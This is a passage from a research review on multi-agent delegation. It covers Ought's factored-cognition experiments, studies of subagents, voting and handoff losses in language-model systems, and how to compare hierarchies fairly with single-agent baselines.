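In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Each participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or break it into sub-questions for others. Problems that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. That would have been a success for factored cognition, but it would not have shown that a group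 can solve problems its members cannot, because each participant could presumably have answered the questions alone.

Ought also ran a relay on mathematical programming puzzles. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteers worked for ten minutes at a time, each passing notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. They solved four of the 40 problems. The longest chain had 41 people, and a one-line bug remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. A participant recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step.

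The relay was a line of workers rather than a hierarchy, but it tested the passing on of half-finished tasks, which every hierarchy needs. It does not show that dividing the problems made them unsolvable, because many may have received too little work. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans expected one person to need 20 to 90 minutes. Some volunteers could not have solved the problems alone, and there was no rigorous comparison with people who worked by themselves.

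In 2019 Ought switched its experiments from producing answers to judging them, because interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees and checking an answer is often easier than producing one (*What we do and why*, 2019). In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The judge could read no more than 650 characters and ask up to six questions, and each question went to a new judge facing the same kind of choice. These trees also grew large. One ran for over two months and used 195 assignments from 22 people without reaching an answer. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

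Ought's most careful experiment used claims about film reviews (Ought, 2020). An expert read a review and wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, with an argument for it. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Several participants then judged each step without seeing the other steps or the review. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the argument contained | Average number of steps | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
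| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 1 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 4.2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Evidence helped, but dividing the argument into more steps made little difference. The gap between 65% and 69% is too small to mean anything, and some judges of the longer arguments had also seen more text. Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. With another reasonable rule, accuracy on the longer arguments fell to 59%. The experts, who worked for Ought, had also been told to choose claims that suited the longer arguments.

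One of the mistakes shows what can be lost by dividing up a text. The false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review would have learned that one of them was a college graduate and that the reviewer meant immature adults. But the clues were scattered, and no short quotation could refute the claim.

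These experiments were inconclusive partly because inexperienced participants, awkward software or a bad strategy could each have caused the results, even if the tasks divide well. Ought wanted to test larger trees next. Wei Dai later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no more recent update.

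### What the theory predicts for language-model agents

Language models remove some of the obstacles that Ought faced. Copies of a model are cheap to run, can work in parallel, and start with the same training, so a strategy that works for one is available to all. Even a twelvefold overhead may be acceptable for a problem that cannot be solved any other way. Training also gives each copy knowledge of calculus and general relativity, so the objection's two examples, as stated, do not apply to current models.

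The objection still applies to ideas that are in no model's training data. An agent's context window is equivalent to the worker's day. If a new idea takes more material to understand than one window can hold, adding agents will not help unless one of them finds a shorter explanation. This happened with calculus, which took mathematicians generations to develop. Students now learn the basics in months because others have simplified it. Step 2 of the argument is therefore weaker than it looks, because the time needed to understand an idea depends on how good the notes are. But writing notes that good may require someone who understands the idea.

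In theory, a hierarchy should have the largest advantage over a single agent when that agent has a tight limit on its context or working time and already knows how to divide the task. There is no theoretical reason to expect an advantage over a single agent that has the same total budget and can keep useful notes. Information theory suggests that the single agent may even do better, because messages between agents can lose information. When a task needs an idea that the agent lacks, many copies can help if a verifier can recognise a good answer, but independent attempts by single agents might work as well as a hierarchy.

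There may also be a minimum level of ability below which organising agents achieves nothing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a suggestion by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate helps only judges who are already capable enough. It also reports that when a weak language model acts as judge, debate does no better than asking that model directly, unless the debaters have information the judge lacks. This evidence is indirect, because debate is not delegation, but it fits the prediction that helpers are most useful when they have read something the lead agent hasn't. A failed experiment with a weak model is therefore poor evidence about a stronger one, whose copies may be able to divide the task and recognise a good answer.

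## How does delegation help an agent, and what does it cost?

Delegation can help an agent in four ways. A subagent starts with a fresh context, several subagents can work at the same time, one agent can check another's work, and different agents can try different approaches. These benefits help with different kinds of difficulty, and a single agent can get some of them without delegating. Delegation also uses extra tokens, and the agents may lose information, interfere with each other's work or make the same mistakes.

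### Fresh contexts

A fresh context helps most when a task's input is too long for one context window, because subagents can divide the input and only their reports enter the lead agent's history. Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to delegate such tasks in this way.

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research system with one level of subagents. The subagents do the searching, which needs little thought but uses many tokens because an agent may open dozens of pages to find one fact. The lead agent decides which hypothesis to pursue, which of two conflicting reports to believe and when to stop. Lan and colleagues then trained a small model on successful runs of the system. It scored 68.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The model they started from scored 43.4% with no means of managing its context.

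This gain combines the effects of training, delegation and a less crowded context window. Lan and colleagues regard their method as a way for a single model to manage its context, since the subagents are the same model and everything passed between them is a summary it wrote. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size whose developers trim its history with simpler rules, scored 67.9%. A single agent that manages its history well may therefore get most of the benefit of fresh contexts, so a fair comparison must let the single agent manage its history too.

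### Parallel work

Several subagents can shorten a task that has many independent parts, or a search through many candidates. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the greatest speed-up that *s* workers can achieve:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours and 80% of it is parallel. Ten agents still need two hours for the serial part, plus 48 minutes for the rest, so the speed-up is about 3.6. Even with unlimited agents, the speed-up could not exceed 5. If every step depends on the one before, *p* is zero and extra agents save no time.

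Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested the law on teams of one to five agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). Each team had to complete twenty programming subtasks, such as the functions of a mathematics library. Eighteen subtasks were independent of each other in the most parallel version, and sixteen depended on one another in the most serial version. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

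When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the teams sped up most on the parallel tasks and barely at all on the serial ones, as the law predicts. With five agents and 90% parallel work, the law again limits the speed-up to about 3.6 times. The typical speed-up on the parallel tasks was 2.19 times, significantly below the limits for the teams' sizes, although the shortfall was not significant for the Claude teams alone. On the serial tasks, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and worked only 1.13 times as fast.

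Teams that had to divide the work themselves did much worse than teams with assigned subtasks. Their median speed-up was 0.88, so they were usually slower than a single agent, while the teams with assigned subtasks reached 1.36. Agents overwrote each other's files, started subtasks before the necessary code existed, and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. The self-organised teams also had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, against 4 for the teams with assigned subtasks. Their one advantage was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones.

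This supports hierarchies over groups of equals, but only indirectly, because no team had a lead agent. The experimenters divided the work perfectly, with no effort from the agents, whereas a real lead agent has to work out the division itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers.

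In real products, parallel work often fails to save time. Li and colleagues found that allowing subagents made Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code slower on average in 14 of 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Token use rose to between 1.4 and 3.3 times that of the single agent. Subagents saved time in 102 of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without them. In one of these, eight Kimi subagents handled the supporting files while the lead agent wrote the core algorithm of a text-extraction tool, and the job took about eight minutes instead of twelve.

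Speed alone doesn't make a harder task solvable, unless there is a deadline.

### Independent checking

Checking helps with long tasks, especially when one mistake spoils everything after it. If a checker catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from the 37% calculated earlier to 90%.

A single agent can also retry the whole task if a verifier can recognise a correct final answer. On the 100-step task, at least one of three attempts succeeds 75% of the time. Retrying becomes impractical as tasks get longer. At 1,000 steps, the unchecked agent succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, whereas the agent whose steps are checked succeeds in 37% of attempts. Checking every step can therefore let an agent complete tasks that would take too many attempts to solve by retrying alone.

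A single agent can check its own work by running a test after each step, which takes little effort for code or formal proofs. Tomašev and colleagues point out that open-ended research, where results are hard to verify, requires either a trusted subagent or intensive supervision. A second agent is most useful in such cases because it can examine an assumption that no existing test covers. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, Codex was writing a set of exercises on computer security. A subagent discovered a requirement of the digital-signature method that the lead agent's solution had to meet. The finished work passed every test, whereas Codex failed the same task without subagents.

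### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extreme demonstration of step-by-step checking. It describes a system called MAKER, tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models of the time could write out the solution for five or six disks but almost always failed with more. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model even then.

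Each agent in MAKER makes a single move. Its prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a method for choosing the next move. The agent replies with a move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next agent. For every move, the program collects answers from separate copies of the agent until one answer is *k* votes ahead of all others. It also discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since preliminary experiments suggested that the model's reasoning has gone wrong in such replies. Error rates were about one in a thousand for short replies and about one in ten for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens.

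If a copy gives the right answer with probability *p*, all wrong copies agree with each other, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing *s* moves is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^−*s*

If agents get each move right 99.9% of the time, they would practically never complete a million moves without voting. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises the chance of success to 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes. But the method depends on small subtasks. If each agent made 10,000 moves, only about one copy in 22,000 would get them all right, and the computation needed to reach agreement would rise by roughly the same factor.

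Meyerson and colleagues call this a multi-agent advantage, meaning the system solves a problem that a single agent cannot. But their single agent is one model call that writes out every move. A single agent would be practically the same system as MAKER if its harness cleared its history after every move and asked for each answer several times. MAKER also has no lead agent, because ordinary code divides the task and passes on the results. The models had no tools, and with a programming tool one agent could have written a short program to solve the puzzle.

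Most importantly, Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the method for solving the puzzle. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can follow known instructions for a very long time, not whether they can work out what to do. The researchers acknowledge this, distinguishing execution from insight, and chose the puzzle to isolate execution. MAKER is strong evidence that voting on each step lets agents complete very long tasks, but it provides no evidence about hard steps that nobody knows how to divide.

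In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the agents divided the task themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, outperforming single calls to the same model. This setup is closer to a real hierarchy, although every model's training data includes instructions for long multiplication.

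### Separate lines of search

Different agents can also pursue different approaches, which helps when a task has many possible solutions or one hard step that a model rarely gets right. An agent's history influences everything it does next, so after hours on one approach, it tends to continue with it. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) calls this being stuck in an "idea basin". The paper's theorem-proving system explores alternatives to the first line of reasoning and has a team check each promising answer.

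A lead agent that gives each subagent a different method can succeed more often than the same number of independent attempts. Suppose 95% of attempts start with an obvious method that can't work, and 5% start with a method that works half the time. A single attempt then succeeds 2.5% of the time, and at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 22% of the time. If a lead agent instead lists ten different methods, including the one that works half the time, and assigns one to each subagent, the chance of success is 50%. The advantage disappears if the list omits that method.

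Delegation can produce useful variety even when no one plans for it. Li and colleagues report that when Codex had to rebuild the environment of a programming game called Halite, the lead agent and a subagent each built their own version. The lead agent combined the subagent's map with its own communication code, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. Without subagents, Codex produced a program that would not build. Li and colleagues picked such cases because the run with subagents had gone better, so the cases show how subagents can help but not how often they do.

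### What gets lost between agents

A lead agent can forget to tell a subagent something, and a subagent can leave something out of its report. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the second kind of loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player has to discover that two lamps display the correct settings of two dials. A single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In a relay of eight agents, each played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

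All six models learned less in the relay, which after eight rounds had reached roughly the level a single agent reached after four. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost when it was passed on through notes. The designers had fit all the rules of each game into 300 characters, and agents given that description nearly always won, so the notes' 300-character limit was not the main problem.

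Liu then traced most of the loss to summarising summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier rounds, the relay recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Replacing the agent did no harm by itself, since new agents that received the full record did as well as the single agent. Telling the writers to include evidence or keep a structured list of findings made little difference. An agent may not know which detail will matter until it has seen several rounds, and by then that detail is missing from the note.

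Liu tested a line of agents with very short notes, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary hierarchies. But a deep tree also produces summaries of summaries, and the same remedy applies, which is to let the lead agent read the subagents' original records when it needs them. A single agent that repeatedly compacts its history has this problem too. The loss was largest in games at the edge of a model's ability, which is more worrying for hierarchies. A stronger model lost less in those games and more in harder ones. If this holds generally, the loss from handoffs is largest on the tasks where a hierarchy would be most valuable.

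Instructions can also weaken when one agent hands a task to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measured how many of a task's binding conditions survived a handoff. Light summaries kept 66.7% of them, normal handoffs 35.0% and compressed ones 24.2%. The shorter versions also simulated more handoffs and put more emphasis on delivering the work, so length alone may not explain the difference.

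Many models are also bad at judging what a subagent needs to know. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) had 27 models write the prompts for teams of agents. In one arrangement, about a quarter of the time, the models gave two similar handoff instructions to an agent that had no use for them. Other prompts looked tidy but lacked background the subagent needed. Sometimes the models put the instruction to read a document inside that document.

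### Repeated work and conflicting assumptions

A subagent may repeat work if it doesn't know what others have already done. Lan and colleagues found that subagents with only a brief instruction searched aimlessly or investigated facts that the lead agent had already confirmed. Their lead agent therefore has to explain why a subtask matters, what it has established and which directions it has ruled out. But a subagent that knows the lead agent's thinking may settle on similar ideas instead of searching in a separate direction.

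In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems that were popular at the time and found that they often performed barely better than single agents. They sorted the systems' failures into 14 types in three groups: badly specified tasks and roles, agents that misunderstood or ignored each other, and missing or faulty checks of the results. These groups still apply, but most of those systems followed workflows that people had designed in advance, whereas in current products the lead agent decides when to delegate and to how many subagents.

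Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs of such products and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing the work | 28.5% | Seventeen subagents investigated how a program behaved, but none had the job of writing the replacement. It passed 0 of 785 tests. |
| Managing the subagents | 29.0% | A lead agent waited for 20 subagents, expecting them to have two hours. The task ended after 40 minutes, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. |
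| Passing on context | 9.3% | One subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number. Another wrote tests that expected text. |
| Sharing files and tools | 33.2% | Two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, and one continued with the other's test data. |

Many of these failures look fixable. Giving each subagent its own copy of the files would prevent most of the overwriting, and a lead agent that knew its deadline would not have waited in vain. The lead agent noticed and repaired some of the failures, but even those used up time and tokens that a single agent could have spent on the task.

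The small share attributed to lost context seems to contradict Liu's results. But programming agents share a file system, so they can often look up what a message left out. The figure may also be too low, because a person reading the record of a run can more easily notice two agents overwriting a file than an agent failing to mention a fact.

### Errors that pass upward, and shared blind spots

A lead agent sees only a subagent's report, so it can mistake a guess for a finding. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any evidence. In another team, agents criticised each other's forecasts until the correct minority view disappeared. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied much more when no lead agent checked the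 work of the others. As a partial remedy, Lan and colleagues require subagents to cite a web page for every important conclusion, so that the lead agent can check it.

Checking each part separately can miss mismatches between parts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. The function that returned a number and the tests that expected text might each have looked correct to a checker that saw only one of them.

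Checkers also share blind spots with the agents they check when both run on the same model. In the earlier example, a checker that caught nine out of ten mistakes raised the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. If half the mistakes come from a shared blind spot, and the checker catches nine out of ten of the rest, the error rate per step falls only to 0.55% and the success rate is 58%.

Shared mistakes nearly defeated the voting in MAKER. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, so most mistakes were independent. But in the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting because many copies of the model confused the top and bottom of one peg and proposed the same illegal move. They described the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes, and the correct answer eventually won.

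Interaction between copies can also create biases that no copy has alone. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports experiments in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for picking the same word. Groups sometimes settled on a word that their members individually disfavoured, or reliably preferred one word when each member had no preference. There was no correct word, so the experiments don't measure accuracy, but they show that agreement among interacting copies is weak evidence of what each would conclude independently.

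Meyerson and colleagues suggest making the copies' mistakes more independent by rewording the prompt for each copy or using different models. If a team using several models beats a single agent using one model, the gain may come from the additional models rather than from how the agents are organised.

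## What should a hierarchy be compared with?

A hierarchy that beats a single agent usually has advantages besides its organisation. It may have used more tokens, made more attempts or included a stronger model. To test whether the hierarchy itself made the difference, an experimenter has to give the same advantages to a system without a hierarchy and see whether the gap remains.

| Compare the hierarchy with | Rival explanation for its success |
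| --- | --- |
| One agent with the same budget | The hierarchy used more computation. |
| One agent at higher reasoning effort | One agent would have done as well by thinking for longer. |
| *k* independent attempts, with the same way of choosing between them | The hierarchy had more chances to get lucky. |
| One agent that summarises its own history | A less crowded context would have been enough. |
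| A flat team, with no agent in charge | Extra agents help even without a leader. |
| A single agent with equal training | The gain came from training. |
| The strongest model in the team, working alone | One good model did the work. |
| The same hierarchy with a ready-made division of the task | The success depended on a plan that people supplied. |

### More computation or more thinking

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes the basic choice under a fixed computing budget as one between scaling up (making one agent stronger) and scaling out (running more agents). A language-model agent can be scaled up by letting it take more steps or think longer before each step. Many current models have a setting, called reasoning effort, for how long they think.

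Two systems given the same limit can use very different amounts of it. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set the same limit on thinking tokens (those a model uses for intermediate reasoning) for one agent and five kinds of team. The single agent used far fewer than the teams. In the DeepDive web-research test, Gandhi and colleagues let the single agent take up to 20,000 steps. On the questions both systems solved, it took about five, while the recursive agents, which could delegate to copies of themselves, took 121.

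If a single agent stops early, its score doesn't measure what it could do with the whole budget. Tran and Kiela also tried a version of the single agent that was told to list ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering. This helped mainly the Gemini models, whose interface also had faults in how it controlled thinking budgets.

### Repeated attempts

A hierarchy that starts many subagents may succeed only because one of them gets lucky. The matching baseline is a single agent that attempts the whole task *k* times. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

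pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A hierarchy that costs as much as those 50 attempts and solves 60% of such tasks therefore does no better than running the single agent repeatedly.

However, the 64% is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. On average, one of the 50 answers is right. A verifier, such as a set of tests, can identify it, but choosing at random brings the success rate back to 2%. A majority vote would usually fail too, because any wrong answer that appeared twice would beat a right answer that appeared once.

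The hierarchy and the repeated attempts therefore need the same method for choosing a final answer. If a lead agent can run tests before choosing between its subagents' answers, the single agent should be able to use the same tests to choose between its attempts. When no verifier exists, pass@*k* is an upper limit that repeated attempts can't reach in practice. A hierarchy that beats this limit has met a demanding standard, but one that falls short may still be the best system available.

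The formula also overstates the gain from repetition when tasks differ in *p*. Here are three sets of tasks on which an agent's average success rate is 2%:

- It has a 2% chance on every task. Its pass@50 is 64%.
- It has a 20% chance on a tenth of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its pass@50 is 10%.
- It always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the others. Its pass@50 is 2%.

Putting the average *p* into the formula gives 64% in all three cases. An experimenter therefore has to run the attempts on each task and count how many tasks have at least one success.

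Gandhi and colleagues compared recursive agents with repeated attempts by a single agent on their crafting tasks. The trained single agent solved 20% of the hard recipes per attempt. If it had been equally likely to solve each recipe, 25 attempts would have solved 99.6% of them. They solved only 48%, so about half the recipes were practically out of the single agent's reach. The recursive agents solved 88% in one attempt, using about half as many steps as the 25 attempts combined. The comparison even favoured the single agent by assuming that it could undo its crafting and start afresh each time. Repetition therefore doesn't explain the recursive agents' gain, although recipes made up of smaller recipes are ideal for delegation.

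A majority vote is an easier baseline to beat than a verifier. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with recent models, the benefit of voting levels off after a few attempts, and accuracy sometimes falls with many. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared voting with two methods in which agents interact. A single attempt scored 64.3%. Voting added 4.4 percentage points, debate added 5.7, and a mixture of agents, in which each layer of agents works from the previous layer's answers, added 7.1. The interacting agents beat voting with comparable compute, but voting on independent attempts was enough to get most of the improvement.

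A single agent can also split its budget into many short attempts or fewer long ones. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs along with proofs of their correctness, found that the trade-off between the number and length of attempts depends on the total budget. A single agent whose budget is badly split is too weak a baseline for judging a hierarchy.

### Cleaner contexts and flat teams

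SearchSwarm's results suggested that a single agent can get much of the benefit of fresh contexts by managing its own history. The closest test of this in the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues is a chain of agents that each read one part of a long transcript and pass a summary to the next. This is practically the same as one agent that keeps replacing its history with a summary. On Oolong-Real, the chain scored 0.203 out of 1, and the recursive agents scored 0.320.

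But the chain took only 5.5 steps on average, while the recursive agents took about 60, and its model had learned to work alone rather than in a chain. A stronger baseline would be an agent trained to summarise its own history and allowed to use the rest of the budget to reread.

Comparing a hierarchy with a flat team can show whether a lead agent contributes anything beyond extra workers. In CooperBench (2026), each task is to add two features to the same program, and the combined code has to pass hidden tests for both. Two agents of equal standing, sharing code through ordinary version-control software, passed 51% of the tasks. One agent working alone passed 56%, and a team with a lead agent passed 61%. The led team's advantage was therefore 10 percentage points over the flat pair, but only 5 over the single agent.

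The led team also had a shared task list and scratchpad, which the flat pair did not. According to CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, removing either one made the team perform worse than a single agent. These tools may have mattered more than the leader. Testing this would require giving the flat pair the same tools without adding a leader.

### Training and stronger models

Researchers often train a model to delegate and then compare it with an ordinary model. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, show how misleading this can be. On their version of the crafting test, all systems used the same small model:

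| System | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Single agent, untrained | 23% |
| Recursive agents, untrained | 26% |
| Single agent, trained | 33% |
| Recursive agents, trained with Gandhi and colleagues' method | 69% |

Comparing the trained recursive agents with the untrained single agent would show a gain of 46 points, but ten of those points come from training alone. The untrained model gained only three points from being able to delegate, so an experiment without training can underestimate what a hierarchy could do.

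Equal training for a hierarchy and a single agent is hard to define. Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the recursive agents for each completed subtask as well as for the whole task, which made learning easier. When they rewarded every agent only for the final result, success fell from 89% to 79%. A single agent could also be rewarded for intermediate items, which might remove part of its deficit.

The limits on each agent also matter. Lyu and colleagues allowed 20 steps per agent, so a single agent had 20 steps, while a hierarchy had another 20 for each subagent it started. Their trained single agent solved none of the hard tasks. Gandhi and colleagues gave their trained single agent far more steps and a larger context window, and it solved 20% of their hard tasks. It averaged 252 steps on the tasks that the recursive agents also solved, so an agent limited to 20 steps couldn't have solved a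 task of that length, however capable it was.

When a team uses several models, the fair comparison is with the best of them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that a team combining GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on DROP, a test of reading comprehension. A team using only GPT-4o mini scored 83.1, and a team using only Haiku scored 86.8. Comparing the mixed team only with the GPT-4o mini team would make combining models look beneficial, even though the Haiku team scored higher than both.

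Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four different models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. On all five benchmarks, the best model working alone scored higher than the team. Most of the gaps were one or two points on 100 questions and could be due to chance, but on the mathematics benchmark the best model scored 73.5% and the team 63%.

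The paper's headline figures, which put the teams 6% to 41% behind their "expert", use a stricter standard. The "expert" in these figures is an ideal that gets a question right whenever any member does. Like pass@*k* without a verifier, it is an upper limit that no real system could be sure of reaching. Neither comparison tests a lead agent, because the members had equal standing.

### A ready-made plan

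A team of agents can succeed because its plan is good. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tests this by giving a single agent the same plan. A program called AFlow used Claude Sonnet 4 to search for good workflows. GPT-4o mini then carried them out, either as separate agents or as one agent playing every role in a single conversation.

On a programming benchmark, the single agent and the team both scored 78.8%. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the single agent scored 68.4 and the team 72.1, but the single agent reduced the estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53. For these fairly short tasks, most of the benefit came from the workflow rather than from having separate agents carry it out.

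The paper also explains why this should be so. If every step sends the same text to the same model, the answers have the same probabilities whether we call the steps one agent or five. Separate agents can change those probabilities only if they see different text, as they usually do on longer tasks.

Testing the hierarchy with a human-written plan is also useful. If its score rises sharply, the lead agent's planning was limiting it. If the hierarchy beats a single agent only when given the plan, the people who wrote the plan did the hardest part, which a hierarchy meant to do original research would have to do itself.

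Detailed instructions can have the same effect as a plan. *Astra* (2025) describes a team of agents that speeds up programs for graphics chips, with separate agents for jobs such as testing and measuring performance. On the most complex program, the single agent did badly because it tested its work on unrepresentative inputs, while the team had an agent whose job was to produce representative ones. Telling the single agent to test on representative inputs might have been enough to fix the problem.

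### Which budget?

*Astra* gave the single agent and the team five rounds of optimisation each "for fairness". The team may still have used more computation, because a round with several agents can contain many more model calls than a round with one.

The choice of unit can even reverse a result. These are averages for the hard recipes that both of the systems trained by Gandhi and colleagues solved:

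| Resource | Single agent | Recursive agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 252 | 694 |
| Elapsed time | 180 seconds | 73 seconds |
| All tokens | 8.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Input tokens that were not cached | 1,000 | 188,000 |
| Output tokens | 26,000 | 72,000 |

The recursive agents took almost three times as many steps as a single agent but used a seventh of the tokens. They used fewer tokens because subagents have short histories, which keep their input small. A single agent's harness resends the whole history to the model at every step, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

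Most of the repeated text costs little, however, because a provider can cache its processed form and charge much less when the model reads it again. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports prices of $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. At those prices, excluding the charge for writing to the cache, the single agent's work would cost $2.24 and the recursive agents' work $2.39.

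The price of cached tokens had just fallen from $0.50 per million. At the old cache price, with other prices unchanged, the single agent would cost about $4.80 and the recursive agents $2.70. Without caching, they would cost about $35 and $6. These amounts are only illustrative because the experiment used a much smaller model, but they show that a provider's price change can determine which system costs less.

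The resource that should be held equal between a hierarchy and a single agent depends on the claim. A customer cares about money and time, while a laboratory with a fixed number of chips cares about computation. Matching elapsed time favours hierarchies, because ten subagents working at once can use ten times as many tokens as one agent in the same time. A claim that hierarchies solve harder tasks is most convincing when it holds even if the matched resource is the one that favours the single agent.

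### A worked case: fifty web applications

In the Vals AI test, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built web applications alone and as teams, and agents tested the applications in a web browser. The full results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Costs below are means per application, and times are medians.

| Model and effort | Single agent | Team | Difference in score (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
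| Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) |
| Opus, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) |

The 7.3-point gain of Sol's medium-effort team is the only statistically significant difference of the four, and it remains significant after correcting for the four comparisons. Reporting only this row would make teams look effective.

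But a single Sol agent at maximum effort scored 89%, about four points more than the medium-effort team. It cost 1.6 times as much as the team and took three times as long. The team is therefore a reasonable choice for a customer in a hurry, but it didn't reach a score that a single agent couldn't.

The study did not test a single agent at the team's cost of $3.07, which would be the direct comparison. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results gives about 83.5% at that cost, or 85.3% if the score rises with the logarithm of cost. The team scored 84.9%, so its advantage might disappear at equal spending. Sol could also have built every application twice at medium effort for $2.44, and a tester could have kept the better version.

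Changing the model was a better use of money than adding a team. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while Sol's team at maximum effort scored 90.4% for $8.54. The difference in score could be due to chance, but the team cost more than twice as much.

The Opus results leave open whether teams help stronger models. Every Opus score was close to or above 90%, which left little room for improvement, and the interval at maximum effort includes gains of up to 8.3 points. At that effort, the team cost five times as much as the single agent. Vals AI attributes most of the extra spending on teams to cached input, because each subagent's harness repeatedly sends the application's specification and the subagent's own work to the model.

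Each set-up ran only once, so the intervals show the uncertainty in the average but not whether a team reliably improves particular applications. The lead agents were also told to check the finished work as well as to delegate. Some of Sol's gain could come from the instruction to check, which a single agent could also have been given.

### A checklist for a fair test

- Choose the hard tasks using separate runs, and make them difficult enough that a single agent usually fails.
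- Give both systems the same model, tools, training and relevant instructions. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* describes an experiment that held prompts, tools and computation constant while varying the model and the arrangement of agents.
- Match the budget in a stated unit. Report tokens, cached tokens, steps, money and time for both systems, including what each actually used.
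- Let the single agent spend its budget well, through higher effort, longer work with a summarised history, or repeated attempts with the same selector. Choose between these on separate tasks.
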